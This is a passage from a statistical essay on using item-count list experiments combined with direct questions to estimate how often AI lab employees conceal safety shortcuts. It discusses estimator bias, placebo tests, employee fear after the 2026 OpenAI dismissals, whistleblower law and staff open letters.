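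In the original studies, the difference in means for nuclear power was 25 points higher when the direct question came first, and for CNN it was 31 points lower. The combined estimates moved by only about 4 and 5 points. This is partly because the combined estimate consists largely of direct answers when half the respondents say yes, and those answers hardly changed with the order. The smaller shifts don't mean that people counted more accurately. In the replication, the combined estimate for CNN also moved by 31 points.

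These studies are good evidence that the variance formula works as expected on real answers, but weaker evidence that the estimates are correct. Nobody knew the true prevalence of any of the five attitudes or habits, and the placebo tests rejected the assumptions for some topics.

### Why fear removes the gain

The combined estimator reduces variance by roughly the share of respondents who answer yes to the direct question, or somewhat more, so the question adds little precision if lab staff rarely admit to shortcuts. The next table holds prevalence at 20% of 1,000 respondents and varies only how many of the 200 shortcut-takers admit it.

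| Shortcut-takers who admit it | Bias of the direct question | Variance reduction from combining | Standard error of the combined estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −20 points | 0% | 5.8 points |
| One quarter (the running example) | −15 points | 5.5% | 5.6 points |
| One half | −10 points | 11% | 5.4 points |
| Three quarters | −5 points | 17% | 5.3 points |
| All | 0 | 23% | 5.1 points |

The gain is greatest in the last row, where the surveyor doesn't need an item count because the direct question alone would be unbiased, with a standard error of 1.3 points. As fear increases, the surveyor needs the item count more because direct answers become less trustworthy, but those answers also do less to make the count precise. Adding a direct question to survey a small lab therefore works best where staff already speak freely.

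In the running example, the 5.5% reduction has about the same effect as adding 59 respondents. A double list with unrelated control counts would give a much larger reduction, and adding the direct answers to that design would lower its standard error only from 4.1 to 4.0 points.

*Combining List Experiments with Direct Questions using combinedListDirect()* (Coppock), the guide to the method's software, uses an example of 1,500 simulated people, of whom 500 admit to the behaviour, 500 hide it and 500 have nothing to admit. A third of the sample therefore says yes to the direct question, almost seven times the share in the lab example. The guide also shows how to gain precision by adjusting for background characteristics that predict people's counts. For lab staff, the obvious ones are job role, seniority and years at the company. An employer would use the same details to identify someone,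 so asking for them could make answers less honest, and that loss could outweigh the gain in precision.

The direct question also forces 200 people to incriminate themselves or lie. Aronow and colleagues write that they would not recommend their method where an admission would compromise respondents' safety, and give the example of Pashtun villagers asked whether they support NATO forces. An engineer at an AI lab risks a career rather than a life, but the same concern applies to some extent. Reducing the standard error by 0.2 points would not justify asking lab staff the question. The justification would have to be the placebo tests it makes possible.

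The direct question is also hard to place. Putting it before the list guarantees treatment independence, because respondents answer it before seeing any list. But it reveals what the survey is about, and a withholder who has just answered no may want their count to match. Putting it after the list avoids these problems but lets the list influence the answer. Aronow and colleagues recommend randomising the order. *misreport vignette*, Gregory Eady's guide to software for a related regression method, advises placing the two questions far apart, because people may remember what they counted and repeat it for consistency. That is difficult in a five-minute survey.

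Eady's method estimates prevalence and also models which kinds of people hide the truth when asked directly. A lab could use it to study whether junior staff hide shortcuts more than senior staff do, but this would take a great deal of data. The guide's simulated survey has 10,000 respondents, nearly half of whom hold the sensitive belief. Its estimate that women are 11 points less likely than men to misreport has a 90% interval from 5 to 17 points. With 1,000 respondents, the interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero.

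### When withholders also hide in the count

The calculations so far assume that people who lie to the direct question become honest when they count. Some may not, since an employee who fears the employer may distrust the list as well. The size of the resulting error depends on the prevalence π and three other quantities:

- a is the share of shortcut-takers who admit it when asked directly.
- q is the share of withholders who also leave the shortcut out of their count.
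- f is the share of all respondents who falsely answer yes to the direct question.

The share who answer yes is πa + f. Withholders make up π(1 − a) of all respondents, but only a fraction 1 − q of them include the shortcut in their count. When the estimator multiplies D by the share who answered no, it therefore recovers π(1 − a)(1 − q) instead of π(1 − a). The two parts add up to:

πa + f + π(1 − a)(1 − q) = π + f − π(1 − a)q

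The bias is whatever remains after subtracting the true prevalence:

f − π(1 − a)q

False confessions raise the estimate, and withholders who also hide the shortcut in their item count lower it. In the running example, withholders make up 15% of respondents, which is π(1 − a). If nobody confesses falsely, the estimate tends to 20% when every withholder counts honestly, 12.5% when half do, and 5% when none do.

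The estimator ignores admitters' counts, so admitters don't appear in the part of the formula about hiding. This is an advantage over the difference in means, which falls by one percentage point for every 1% of respondents who admit the shortcut directly but leave it out of their count. An admitter might do this carelessly or to avoid reporting the maximum when all five items are true. If every shortcut-taker whose honest count would be five reported four, the difference in means would fall to 19.1%, as calculated earlier, and the combined estimate only to 19.3%. If all 50 admitters left the shortcut out of their counts, the difference in means would fall by five points and the combined estimate would not change.

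Respondents who hide a shortcut in both their direct answer and their item count affect both estimators equally. The table below gives the combined estimator's root mean square error, in percentage points, for the running example.

| Withholders who also hide in the count | Average estimate | Root mean square error, 300 respondents | Root mean square error, 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.2 | 5.6 |
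| One quarter | 16.3% | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| One half | 12.5% | 12.5 | 9.3 |
| Three quarters | 8.8% | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| All | 5% | 17.9 | 15.9 |
| *Direct question, for comparison* | *5%* | *15.1* | *15.0* |

With 300 respondents, the combined estimator is closer to the truth than the direct question until about three quarters of the withholders also leave the shortcut out of their item counts. With 1,000 respondents, it is closer until about 93% do. It can still be more accurate with this much dishonesty because the direct question misses every withholder, so counting even a few of them is an improvement.

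If half the withholders hide in the count, the estimate averages 12.5% when the true figure is 20%, and a surveyor can't detect the error from the estimate or its standard error. The 95% confidence interval from a survey of 1,000 people would contain the true figure only about 72% of the time. A larger survey would make this worse, because the interval would shrink around the wrong number. With 5,000 respondents, it would contain the true figure about 14% of the time.

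The easiest case to misread is the one where everyone who withholds the shortcut when asked directly also hides it in the count. The combined estimate would average 5%, the same as the direct answers, because the same 150 frightened people trusted neither method and concealed the shortcut both times. Managers might wrongly conclude that their staff had hidden nothing. The two figures would also agree closely if everyone had answered honestly, so the surveyor couldn't tell from the agreement alone which had happened.

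The same method gives the error caused by a failure of either of the other two assumptions. Suppose the sensitive item alarms people, and leads one in ten of those who answer no to the direct question to report one control item fewer. This design effect would lower the combined estimate by 9.5 points, nearly half of the true prevalence. Even employees who have taken no shortcuts may respond this way, because they may prefer to report a low number on a list that mentions misconduct.

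A failure of treatment independence causes less error in this example. Suppose half of the admitters who see the sensitive item on their list become afraid to admit it and answer no to the direct question, but still count honestly. The estimate would rise to about 21%, or to 22% if all of them did so. The estimate is too high because these people now add to D in the five-item half, while their counterparts in the four-item half still answer yes, so the estimator partly counts both. The error is small only because there are few admitters.

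### Who might confess to a shortcut they never took

Aronow and colleagues point out that monotonicity can fail when different groups face opposite pressures. Moderates may feel pressure to support Muslim teachers in a liberal area and to oppose them in a conservative one. They also suspected that some respondents claimed to watch CNN because it sounded respectable. The assumption may therefore not be safe even in a survey about misconduct, where falsely admitting to something shameful seems irrational.

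No published evidence appears to exist on whether lab staff overstate their own shortcuts, but several kinds of employee might. Someone who thinks the company is reckless may want a survey to show it, and may answer yes on behalf of colleagues. A manager who wants a larger safety budget would have a similar reason. In a team that admires speed, people may boast about skipping a pointless step. Recruiting through a whistleblower group would probably overrepresent the critics.

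If one employee in twenty answered yes regardless of what they had done, four fifths of those employees would be confessing falsely, because 80% of staff have taken no shortcut. Then f would be 4%, and the combined estimate would average 24% if everyone counted honestly. False confessions can also cancel out an error in the opposite direction. If 3% of respondents confess falsely and one withholder in five also leaves the shortcut out of the item count, the estimate is right by accident.

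Mistaken answers also matter when real admissions are rare. Of the 1,000 respondents, 800 have no shortcut to admit. If 1% of them select yes by mistake, they add eight false admissions to the 50 true ones. About one in seven yes answers is then false, although the estimate rises by less than a percentage point.

People may sometimes want to report apparent misconduct. Hatz, Fjelde and Randahl (2023), in *Could vote buying be socially desirable?*, surveyed 2,400 Nigerians after the 2019 general election and asked whether anyone had offered them money to vote in a particular way. The item-count estimate was about 29%, and the direct-question estimate was 22 percentage points higher. Hatz and colleagues argue that some respondents wanted to report an offer because it showed that they belonged to a politician's network and might receive favours later, though many researchers would call the result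 a failed item count.

Hatz and colleagues found no sign that respondents avoided the highest possible count, as people hiding an offer would, and estimated that about 9% chose it regardless of their true answer. The bias seemed to run in opposite directions for Yoruba respondents and others, and the few people who thought a media organisation was behind the survey seemed to under-report. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey was not designed to compare such small groups and inattentive respondents could have produced some of the same patterns. Hatz and colleagues also think that the people who reported an offer had probably received one, in which case the direct answers may be closer to the truth than the count.

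The combined estimator would not help decide between these explanations, because it would start with the roughly 51% who said yes and add any offers that the counts revealed among the rest. Its design therefore favors the direct answers whenever they give a higher estimate than the item count.

The finding about sponsors matters for lab staff because the same employee might hide a shortcut from a survey that seemed to come from management and exaggerate one in a survey that seemed to come from a campaign group. An outside surveyor who worked hard to win the trust of the company's critics could make staff less likely to withhold shortcuts but more likely to confess to them falsely.

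Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated surveys in which two groups misreport in opposite directions. Each survey had 2,000 respondents, and 25% of each group had the sensitive trait. When asked directly, members of one group sometimes hid the trait, and members of the other sometimes claimed it falsely. All respondents answered the item-count question honestly. Over 1,000 runs of each setup, a regression version of the combined estimator overstated the prevalence, and the overestimate grew with the size of the group that claimed the trait falsely. The difference in means was unbiased in every setup.

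The overestimate follows from the bias formula. If the falsely claiming group made up 10% of the sample and all its members without the trait claimed to have it, f would be 7.5%. Hatz and Randahl acknowledge that their setup is artificial, since it implies that most people in that group hold a position they are ashamed of. At a lab the group would probably be much smaller, though the true admitters are also few.

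In another set of simulations, one group hid the trait and the other answered truthfully. The regression estimator was sometimes biased here too, when a background characteristic predicted the trait differently in the two groups. The simple combined estimator avoids this bias because it uses no background characteristics and nobody confesses falsely. A mixture of frightened and relaxed teams would therefore not bias it, as long as the frightened ones counted honestly.

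The simulations also assume that people who confess falsely to a direct question will not inflate their counts on the list. This is reasonable for people who confess because of social pressure, which the privacy of the list relieves, but less so for employees who want the published figure to be high. Those employees have the same reason to add one to their count, and the list keeps the false answer private. If those in the five-item half did so, the difference in means would also rise by f, and switching estimators would not correct the error.

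An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, found that the assumptions behind item counts failed in most of the surveys they examined. In their alternative, every respondent answers three questions related to the sensitive information. The method allows for misreporting in any direction and does not require monotonicity, but lab employees who are nervous about one question on shortcuts may be reluctant to answer three.

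Hatz and Randahl advise using a simpler estimator, such as the difference in means, when monotonicity is doubtful. For lab staff, this raises the standard error only from 5.6 points to 5.8. But the simpler estimator includes the admitters' counts, which the combined estimator excludes, and this biases the estimate downward by up to five points if admitters leave the shortcut out of their counts. A surveyor could publish both estimates from the same answers, since they differ only in how they treat the people who said yes to the direct question.

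## The no-liars assumption when the employer is feared

In the running example, about 75 of the 150 withholders receive the five-item list. Whether they count honestly depends largely on what they think their employer could learn and how it would respond.

### What the assumption requires

A respondent in the five-item half reports a single number with two parts:

reported count = C′ + R

C′ is the number of control items the person includes, and R is 1 if they include the sensitive item and 0 otherwise. As before, C is the person's control count on the four-item list, and S is 1 if they have taken an unreported shortcut. The no-liars assumption is that R = 1 for everyone with S = 1. Formal versions usually add that R = 0 for everyone with S = 0, so that nobody counts a shortcut they never took. The no-design-effects assumption is that C′ = C.

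The surveyor sees only the total, so cannot tell why an employee underreported. For example, an employee who has taken a shortcut and for whom three control items are true should report four but might report three. They may have left out the shortcut, which breaks the no-liars assumption, or a control item, which breaks the no-design-effects assumption. They may also have lowered the total because four looked bad, without leaving out a particular item. The estimate falls by the same amount in each case.

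| What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| A shortcut-taker leaves the shortcut out of the count | No liars |
| Someone sees the sensitive item, becomes wary and leaves out the routine-task item | No design effects |
| Someone who has taken no shortcut answers yes to the direct question | Monotonicity |
| Someone has forgotten a shortcut from ten months ago and leaves it out of the count | No liars, although nobody has lied |

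The last row describes an honest mistake, in which respondents forget that they took a shortcut. Blair and colleagues distinguish memory errors from sensitivity bias, and note that item counts are not designed to reduce such errors. If one in ten of the people who took shortcuts had forgotten, the estimate would average 18% instead of 20%, even if every respondent felt safe. Asking about the past three months instead of twelve would help people remember, but fewer of them would have taken a shortcut in that period.

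### The four conditions at a lab

In Blair and colleagues' theory, sensitivity bias requires the respondent to have someone in mind who could infer their answer, prefers a particular answer, and could penalize them for giving a different one. Removing any one of these four conditions would therefore be enough to make people answer honestly. All four concern what the respondent believes, so even a perfectly secure survey does not help if staff think it leaks.

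A lab employee might have several people in mind at once:

| Whom the employee has in mind | How they might learn the answer | What the employee might fear | What an item count does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives or the security team | They obtain the survey data and link it to names | Dismissal, lost equity, a lawsuit | Hides the answer, except at the maximum count |
| The direct manager | The surveyor publishes team averages | Blame for the team's figure | Very little |
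| Colleagues and fellow shareholders | They read the company's figure in the news | A scandal, a fall in the share price | Nothing |
| The employee themselves | They already know | Shame | Nothing |

Blair and colleagues cite research on vote buying in Russia suggesting that respondents there may be thinking of their employers, because employers have their own ways to retaliate. A question about breaking an employer's safety rules would presumably bring the employer to mind much more readily.

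It isn't obvious which answer the employer prefers. A lab that wants to fix its procedures should prefer the truth, and its executives may sincerely say so, but an employee still has to guess how a particular manager would react to an admission. Most would probably guess that it is safer to answer no.

The last row of the table covers people who find it painful to admit a lapse even in private. Blair and colleagues note that the list doesn't help them because it can't hide the answer from the respondent. An engineer on a safety team who thinks of themselves as careful may leave a skipped test out of their count because it doesn't fit that self-image, even if they have no fear of being caught.

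Of the four conditions, an item count weakens only the second, the belief that someone could infer the answer.

### What a count leaves exposed

The second condition is also met if the employer could infer the answer approximately, so a count of four on the example list is risky, as well as a count of five.

About 10% of the five-item half would report a four or a five if they answered honestly. If all of them reported one fewer, the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. Shortcut-takers would account for 6.4 points of that fall. The other 3.6 points would come from people who took no shortcut but for whom all four control items are true, and who don't want to look guilty. This is a pessimistic case, since many of these people would not notice that their count was high. But it shows that modest caution near the top of the scale can halve the estimate, even on a list that avoids most ceiling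 effects.

The count also does not hide that someone took part. Blair and colleagues observe that on some subjects responding at all is sensitive, and that the bias then appears as missing answers. A lab employee who fills in an outside group's survey has told outsiders something about internal safety practice, even if only a number from zero to five, and the company may have rules about doing so.

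Staff have some reason to think that a lab could trace them. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to find out which employees had seen the information in news stories based on leaks. AIWI drew on public reports and did not ask the companies it described to comment. The tool was meant to trace leaks to the press and could not read answers that an employee typed into an outside website on a personal phone, but it could find a Slack message or email in which that employee told a friend about the survey.

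A survey could remove much of this exposure by keeping no link between answers and names, avoiding company devices, and deleting the individual counts after adding them up. The total would still be published, since that is the purpose of the survey.

### When the total is the threat

Blair and colleagues' fourth condition covers harm to "other individuals, or groups" as well as to the respondent. Suppose a survey finds that one in five employees at a named lab has skipped a required safety step and told nobody. Journalists would report it, regulators might open an inquiry, and customers might leave. An employee could foresee this and report a lower count to prevent it, even if they were certain that nobody would learn their own answer.

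Many lab employees also own part of the company. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic had gone public by late November 2026, so its staff now hold shares whose price could react to such a headline. Everyone who owns shares has this motive, including people who have never skipped a safety step.

In a large survey, though, one person has little effect on the total. If 500 people are in the five-item half, one person who reports one item fewer lowers the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, which will not change the headline or the share price. A purely calculating employee would have no reason to bother. But loyal employees don't make that calculation, and if fifty of them each reported one item fewer, the estimate would fall by 10 points. A message in a company channel asking everyone to "be thoughtful" about an outside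 survey could be enough to prompt them.

The problem is much worse in a small team. Suppose ten engineers review code that AI agents write. Two of them have approved changes without the required review and told nobody. All ten answer the survey, and the surveyor has promised the lab an average for every team.

By chance, each half includes one of the two shortcut-takers. The five people with four items report 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2.0. The five people with five items honestly report 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3, where the final 3 includes the shortcut, for an average of 2.2. The estimate is 20%, which happens to match the true rate.

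The shortcut-taker can foresee that the manager would learn of a problem in the team from the survey, and that everybody would wonder who was responsible. If the shortcut-taker reports two instead of three, both averages are 2.0 and the estimate is zero, so one false count clears the whole team. An innocent colleague who wants to protect the others could get the same result by leaving a book out of their count.

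The manager might also work out more than the average was meant to reveal, because people who eat lunch together know things like who is learning Spanish. If the manager knows that the control counts of the five people with the longer list add up to 10, a reported total of 11 means that exactly one of the five took a shortcut. If three of them had no reviews to do that year, only the other two could have taken it.

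Innocent teams have reason to worry as well. The standard error for a team of ten is about 59 percentage points, so the result is mostly noise. If nobody in the team had taken a shortcut and everybody counted honestly, the estimate would still be 40% or more about 29% of the time. A manager who didn't understand sampling error would conclude that much of the team had broken the rules, so an engineer who foresaw this would have a sensible reason to report a low number.

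The surveyor can deal with the team problem by promising never to calculate team figures, which are useless anyway. Harm to the company is harder to avoid. The surveyor could publish only a pooled figure for several labs, so that no company stands out. This would lose little information, because an item count can detect only very large differences between labs. But staff might still worry about the reputation of the whole industry, and they would have to trust the surveyor not to publish the separate figures later.

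### The October 2026 dismissals

The most recent evidence on what lab staff might fear is OpenAI's dismissal of three people who worked on safety there, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

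OpenAI and the fired employees disagree about the reasons for the firings. Korbak said that OpenAI cited, only verbally, the way Korbak had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Korbak as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says that OpenAI complained of too much talk with outside safety organisations and implied that Balesni had leaked company secrets, which Balesni denies. Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email, but said that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had never acted on a request to remove it.

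OpenAI says a "thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot check either account.

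In a joint letter reported by Forlini, the three wrote that the dismissals and the talk that followed were making current staff "afraid to speak". They have an interest in saying so, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. Still, the theory depends on what the remaining employees believe, and either account could make them more careful. Employees could be fired for talking to outsiders about safety if the three are right. OpenAI's account is that it investigates how staff handle information and fires people for breaches, which it doesn't explain publicly.

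Neither account involves anyone who admitted to a safety shortcut. The case is therefore better evidence that staff may avoid an outside survey than that those who take part would leave a shortcut out of their count. An employee might reasonably worry that answering questions about internal procedures counts as mishandling sensitive information. A surveyor could reduce this worry by getting each lab to state in writing that its staff may take part, but the survey would then look more like the employer's own.

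### Exit agreements and company policies

In 2024, OpenAI staff objected to exit agreements that barred them from criticising the company and under which they could lose their shares if they did. OpenAI then said it would release former employees from the terms. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for the change but wrote that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

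Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing. AIWI estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. It also cites a forum post which claimed that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released others who did not confirm it publicly.

By 2025, OpenAI was describing different terms to the Future of Life Institute. It said its agreements contained no non-disparagement clauses, except for mutual ones with particular people, and that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but not reports made internally or to regulators. Answering a survey by a university or nonprofit is neither kind of report, so a cautious employee might not know whether the confidentiality clauses allowed it.

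The labs' answers to the institute describe fairly strong protection for people who report concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their policies allowed anonymous reports and protected people who reported in good faith without being certain. The first three also specified technical measures to protect a reporter's identity and said their policies set out penalties for managers who retaliate. xAI specified no technical measures, and its policy detailed none of the provisions the institute asked about. The answers describe the companies' rules in 2025 but don't show how the companies apply them.

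Even a non-retaliation policy that worked perfectly would not cover survey respondents who admit to taking shortcuts themselves, because it protects people who report problems. A company can promise not to punish employees for raising concerns and still discipline an engineer for skipping a test. The engineer would face ordinary discipline, not retaliation, and may think it deserved.

### What California law covers

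SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, has the same gap. The text on FindLaw forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee for disclosing information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the reported problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the state's frontier AI rules.

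An item count would meet none of these requirements. The surveyor is not on the list of recipients, and a respondent who answers "three" has not disclosed any particular danger. Most shortcuts would also not reach the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *Whistleblower Protections* (2026) gives as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An unread code review would rarely come close to that threshold, but a skipped step could still qualify if it put the company in breach of the state's rules.

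The law also leaves some employees unsure whether it covers them. FindLaw's text of the law defines a covered employee as one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the scope of this definition ambiguous. LawAI reads the law as protecting all employees who report violations of SB 53, but only covered employees who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The protections apply only to people whose employment contracts fall under California law, which leaves out much of the staff in London or Zurich. One supporter of broad protections said the final text had been "winnowed down" to certain people and certain threats, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

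Within the law's scope, employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and their lawyers' fees, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The law also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to anyone who uses it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. If staff trusted that channel, more of them might report their shortcuts, leaving fewer unreported ones for a survey to find. The law would do much less to make the remaining shortcut-takers give honest counts.

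No federal law filled these gaps in July 2026. That month, in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) were still proposing amendments to a bill that they thought already met most requirements for strong legislation.

### Why frightened staff might still count honestly

An employee who takes safety shortcuts may want the problem known. For example, an engineer who approves thousands of lines of code after a quick skim may believe that nobody could review them properly in the time available. Telling a manager could lead to a reprimand, and saying nothing leaves the workload as it is. An honest count lets the engineer anonymously add to the evidence that the procedure doesn't work, so the prospect of a high total is a reason to answer truthfully.

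AIWI's collection of cases gives this argument some support. It lists six named people at AI and large technology companies who raised concerns, in some cases over most of a decade, and sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. Six of these anonymous cases concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Insiders made such disclosures once their names were hidden, even though doing so could embarrass the company and reduce the value of their own shares. The Hill reported that six of the thirteen current and former employees who signed a 2024 letter on the right to warn the public also stayed anonymous.

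More than two dozen sources also spoke to Mills in November 2026 about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

However, these people are a tiny, self-selected part of the workforce, and they were talking about their employers' failings, while the survey needs people to count their own honestly. Some employees are surely in both groups, but someone who skipped a test to meet a deadline and would like to forget it has little in common with someone who contacts a reporter.

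A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election comes closer to the question. Blair and colleagues reanalyse its two item counts, which had the same four control items. When the extra item was receiving money from a party or politician, the item count and the direct question gave similar estimates. When the extra item was having voted for someone because of the money, the item count gave a clearly higher estimate than the direct question. Admitting to such a vote puts more of the blame on the respondent, as admitting to an unreported shortcut does. Some people who would not admit it directly seem to have included it in their counts. Nobody knew the true figure, so the survey can't show how many still left it out.

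### Staff who speak under their own names

Open letters suggest that fear at the labs has limits. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. It lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and the number soon passed 1,200. Several signatories added comments that go well beyond the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development.

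But Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed this letter were hardly defying their employers, since both companies endorsed it. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

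The share of staff who signed differed between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind lab. These figures can't be used to rank the companies by how much their staff fear them. People may not have signed because they disagreed, had never seen the letter or worked in sales, and the organisers may have recruited harder at some companies than at others.

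A letter about military uses of AI is better evidence of dissent. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed it while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. According to the letter, the government's pressure on the companies worked only if employees did not know where others stood. An item count would similarly let people find out how common safety shortcuts are without anyone having to speak up first.

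Jasmine Wang's case shows how little one can infer from employees speaking openly. According to the letter by the three dismissed employees, Wang coined the term "pacing", which more than a thousand lab employees then signed on to. Wang was out of a job about two months later, for disputed reasons. Employees may be comfortable voicing an opinion their executives share and still be unwilling to reveal anything about how their own team works.

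This evidence doesn't show what share of withholders would also hide a shortcut in their counts, but it suggests that a surveyor should first find out what respondents believe about the people who might see their answers, as Blair and colleagues recommend. A surveyor could ask lab staff in a pilot who they think is behind the survey, whether their employer could trace an answer, and what would happen if the company's overall figure became public. These questions are much easier to answer honestly than one about shortcuts. If staff mostly feared being identified, an item count run from outside the company would work well. If they mostly feared the company's figure becoming public, pooling several labs would help more than adding protection for each person's answer.

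## What the direct-question placebo tests can detect

Asking staff who they think might see their answers reveals their beliefs, but not how they count the items. Aronow and colleagues propose a more direct check. If everyone who gives an item count also answers the direct question, the surveyor can see whether the two sets of answers are consistent. They derive two placebo tests from this and write that the results "may give researchers more confidence" in the estimates. The no-liars assumption most needs checking in a survey of frightened staff.

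*Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* explains that statistics alone can't show whether respondents answer the item count truthfully, because the surveyor doesn't know their true answers. The direct question gets around this for employees who openly admit to a shortcut, since they have presumably taken one.

### The argument for Placebo Test I

Placebo Test I uses only the people who answer yes to the direct question. The argument for it has five steps.

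1. Nobody answers yes falsely, so everyone who answers yes has taken an unreported shortcut.
2. The list a person saw doesn't change their direct answer, so the people who answer yes in the two halves are comparable.
3. These people include the shortcut in their count when it is on the list, and they count the control items as they would have done without it.
4. Among people who answer yes, the average count must therefore be exactly one higher in the five-item half.
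5. If the survey finds a difference close to one, the surveyor can have more confidence in the assumptions.

If monotonicity, treatment independence, no liars and no design effects all hold, the predicted difference is exactly one. Finding a difference of one does not prove that they hold, because it can also occur when some of them are false.

If B is the measured difference among people who answered yes, the test statistic is:

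z = (B − 1) ÷ √(s₅² ÷ n₅ + s₄² ÷ n₄)

Here n₅ and n₄ are the numbers of people who answered yes in the five-item and four-item halves, and s₅² and s₄² are the variances of their counts. The survey fails the test if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance about 5% of the time when all the assumptions hold. In one of the Mechanical Turk studies, B was 0.696 for people who said they watched CNN, with a standard error of 0.143, so z was −2.13 and the CNN question failed.

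Aronow and colleagues also describe a stricter version of the test. If the assumptions hold, the whole distribution of counts should shift up by one, not just the average. For instance, nobody who sees five items and answers yes to the direct question should report a count of zero, because that would contradict their answer.

### What the difference depends on

As before, πa is the share of all respondents who have taken a shortcut and admit it, and f is the share who answer yes falsely. Let r be the share of admitters who leave the shortcut out of their count. Adding the sensitive item to the list then raises the admitters' average count by 1 − r. It doesn't raise the counts of people who confess falsely but count honestly. Across everyone who answers yes, the expected difference is:

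B = πa(1 − r) ÷ (πa + f)

This equals one only if r and f are both zero. The formula does not contain q, the share of withholders who hide the shortcut in their count, because withholders answer no and the test leaves them out. In the running example, where the true prevalence is 20%, the consequences are as follows:

| Withholders who hide in the count | Average combined estimate | Expected difference in Placebo Test I |
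|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1 |
| One half | 12.5% | 1 |
| All | 5% | 1 |

If the admitters count honestly, the survey has a 95% chance of passing the test in every row. A survey that estimates 5% and passes could still be missing three quarters of the people who took shortcuts.

The test also leaves out the 800 people who have taken no shortcut, so it would usually miss the design effect described earlier, in which alarm at the sensitive item lowers the combined estimate by 9.5 points. Even if the item also alarmed one in ten admitters, a survey with 50 admitters would fail the test only about 7% of the time.

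Placebo Test I uses only the admitters' item counts, which the combined estimator ignores. A survey could therefore fail the test because admitters count badly, even if its combined estimate is correct. The test is more relevant to the difference in means, which uses those counts.

False confessions bias the combined estimate, and the test can detect some of them. Suppose 4% of respondents answer yes falsely and 5% admit real shortcuts. If the false confessors all count honestly, B falls to 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56, and a survey of 1,000 has about a 62% chance of failing the test. But if they all added one to their counts, B would stay at one, and the test would miss them.

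### From admitters to withholders

To treat a pass as evidence about withholders, the surveyor must also assume that withholders leave the shortcut out of their counts about as often as admitters do (q ≈ r). Neither placebo test checks this assumption.

Fear makes the assumption implausible. Suppose the 200 shortcut-takers are ranked from least to most frightened, and the first 50 answer yes to the direct question. The list offers some protection, so more people answer it honestly, perhaps the first 125. In that case 75 of the 150 withholders count honestly, and the combined estimate averages 12.5%. All 50 admitters are among the 125 who count honestly, so r is zero. It would also be zero if all 200 counted honestly, or only the first 50. On this account, fear can lead to a failed test only if some people find the list more frightening than the direct question.

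Real employees would not all fit this pattern. Some frightened people might still answer yes to the direct question on principle, and others might trust the list completely but refuse to put an admission in writing. If everyone who withheld a direct admission trusted the list, the estimate would be right, but the test could not confirm it.

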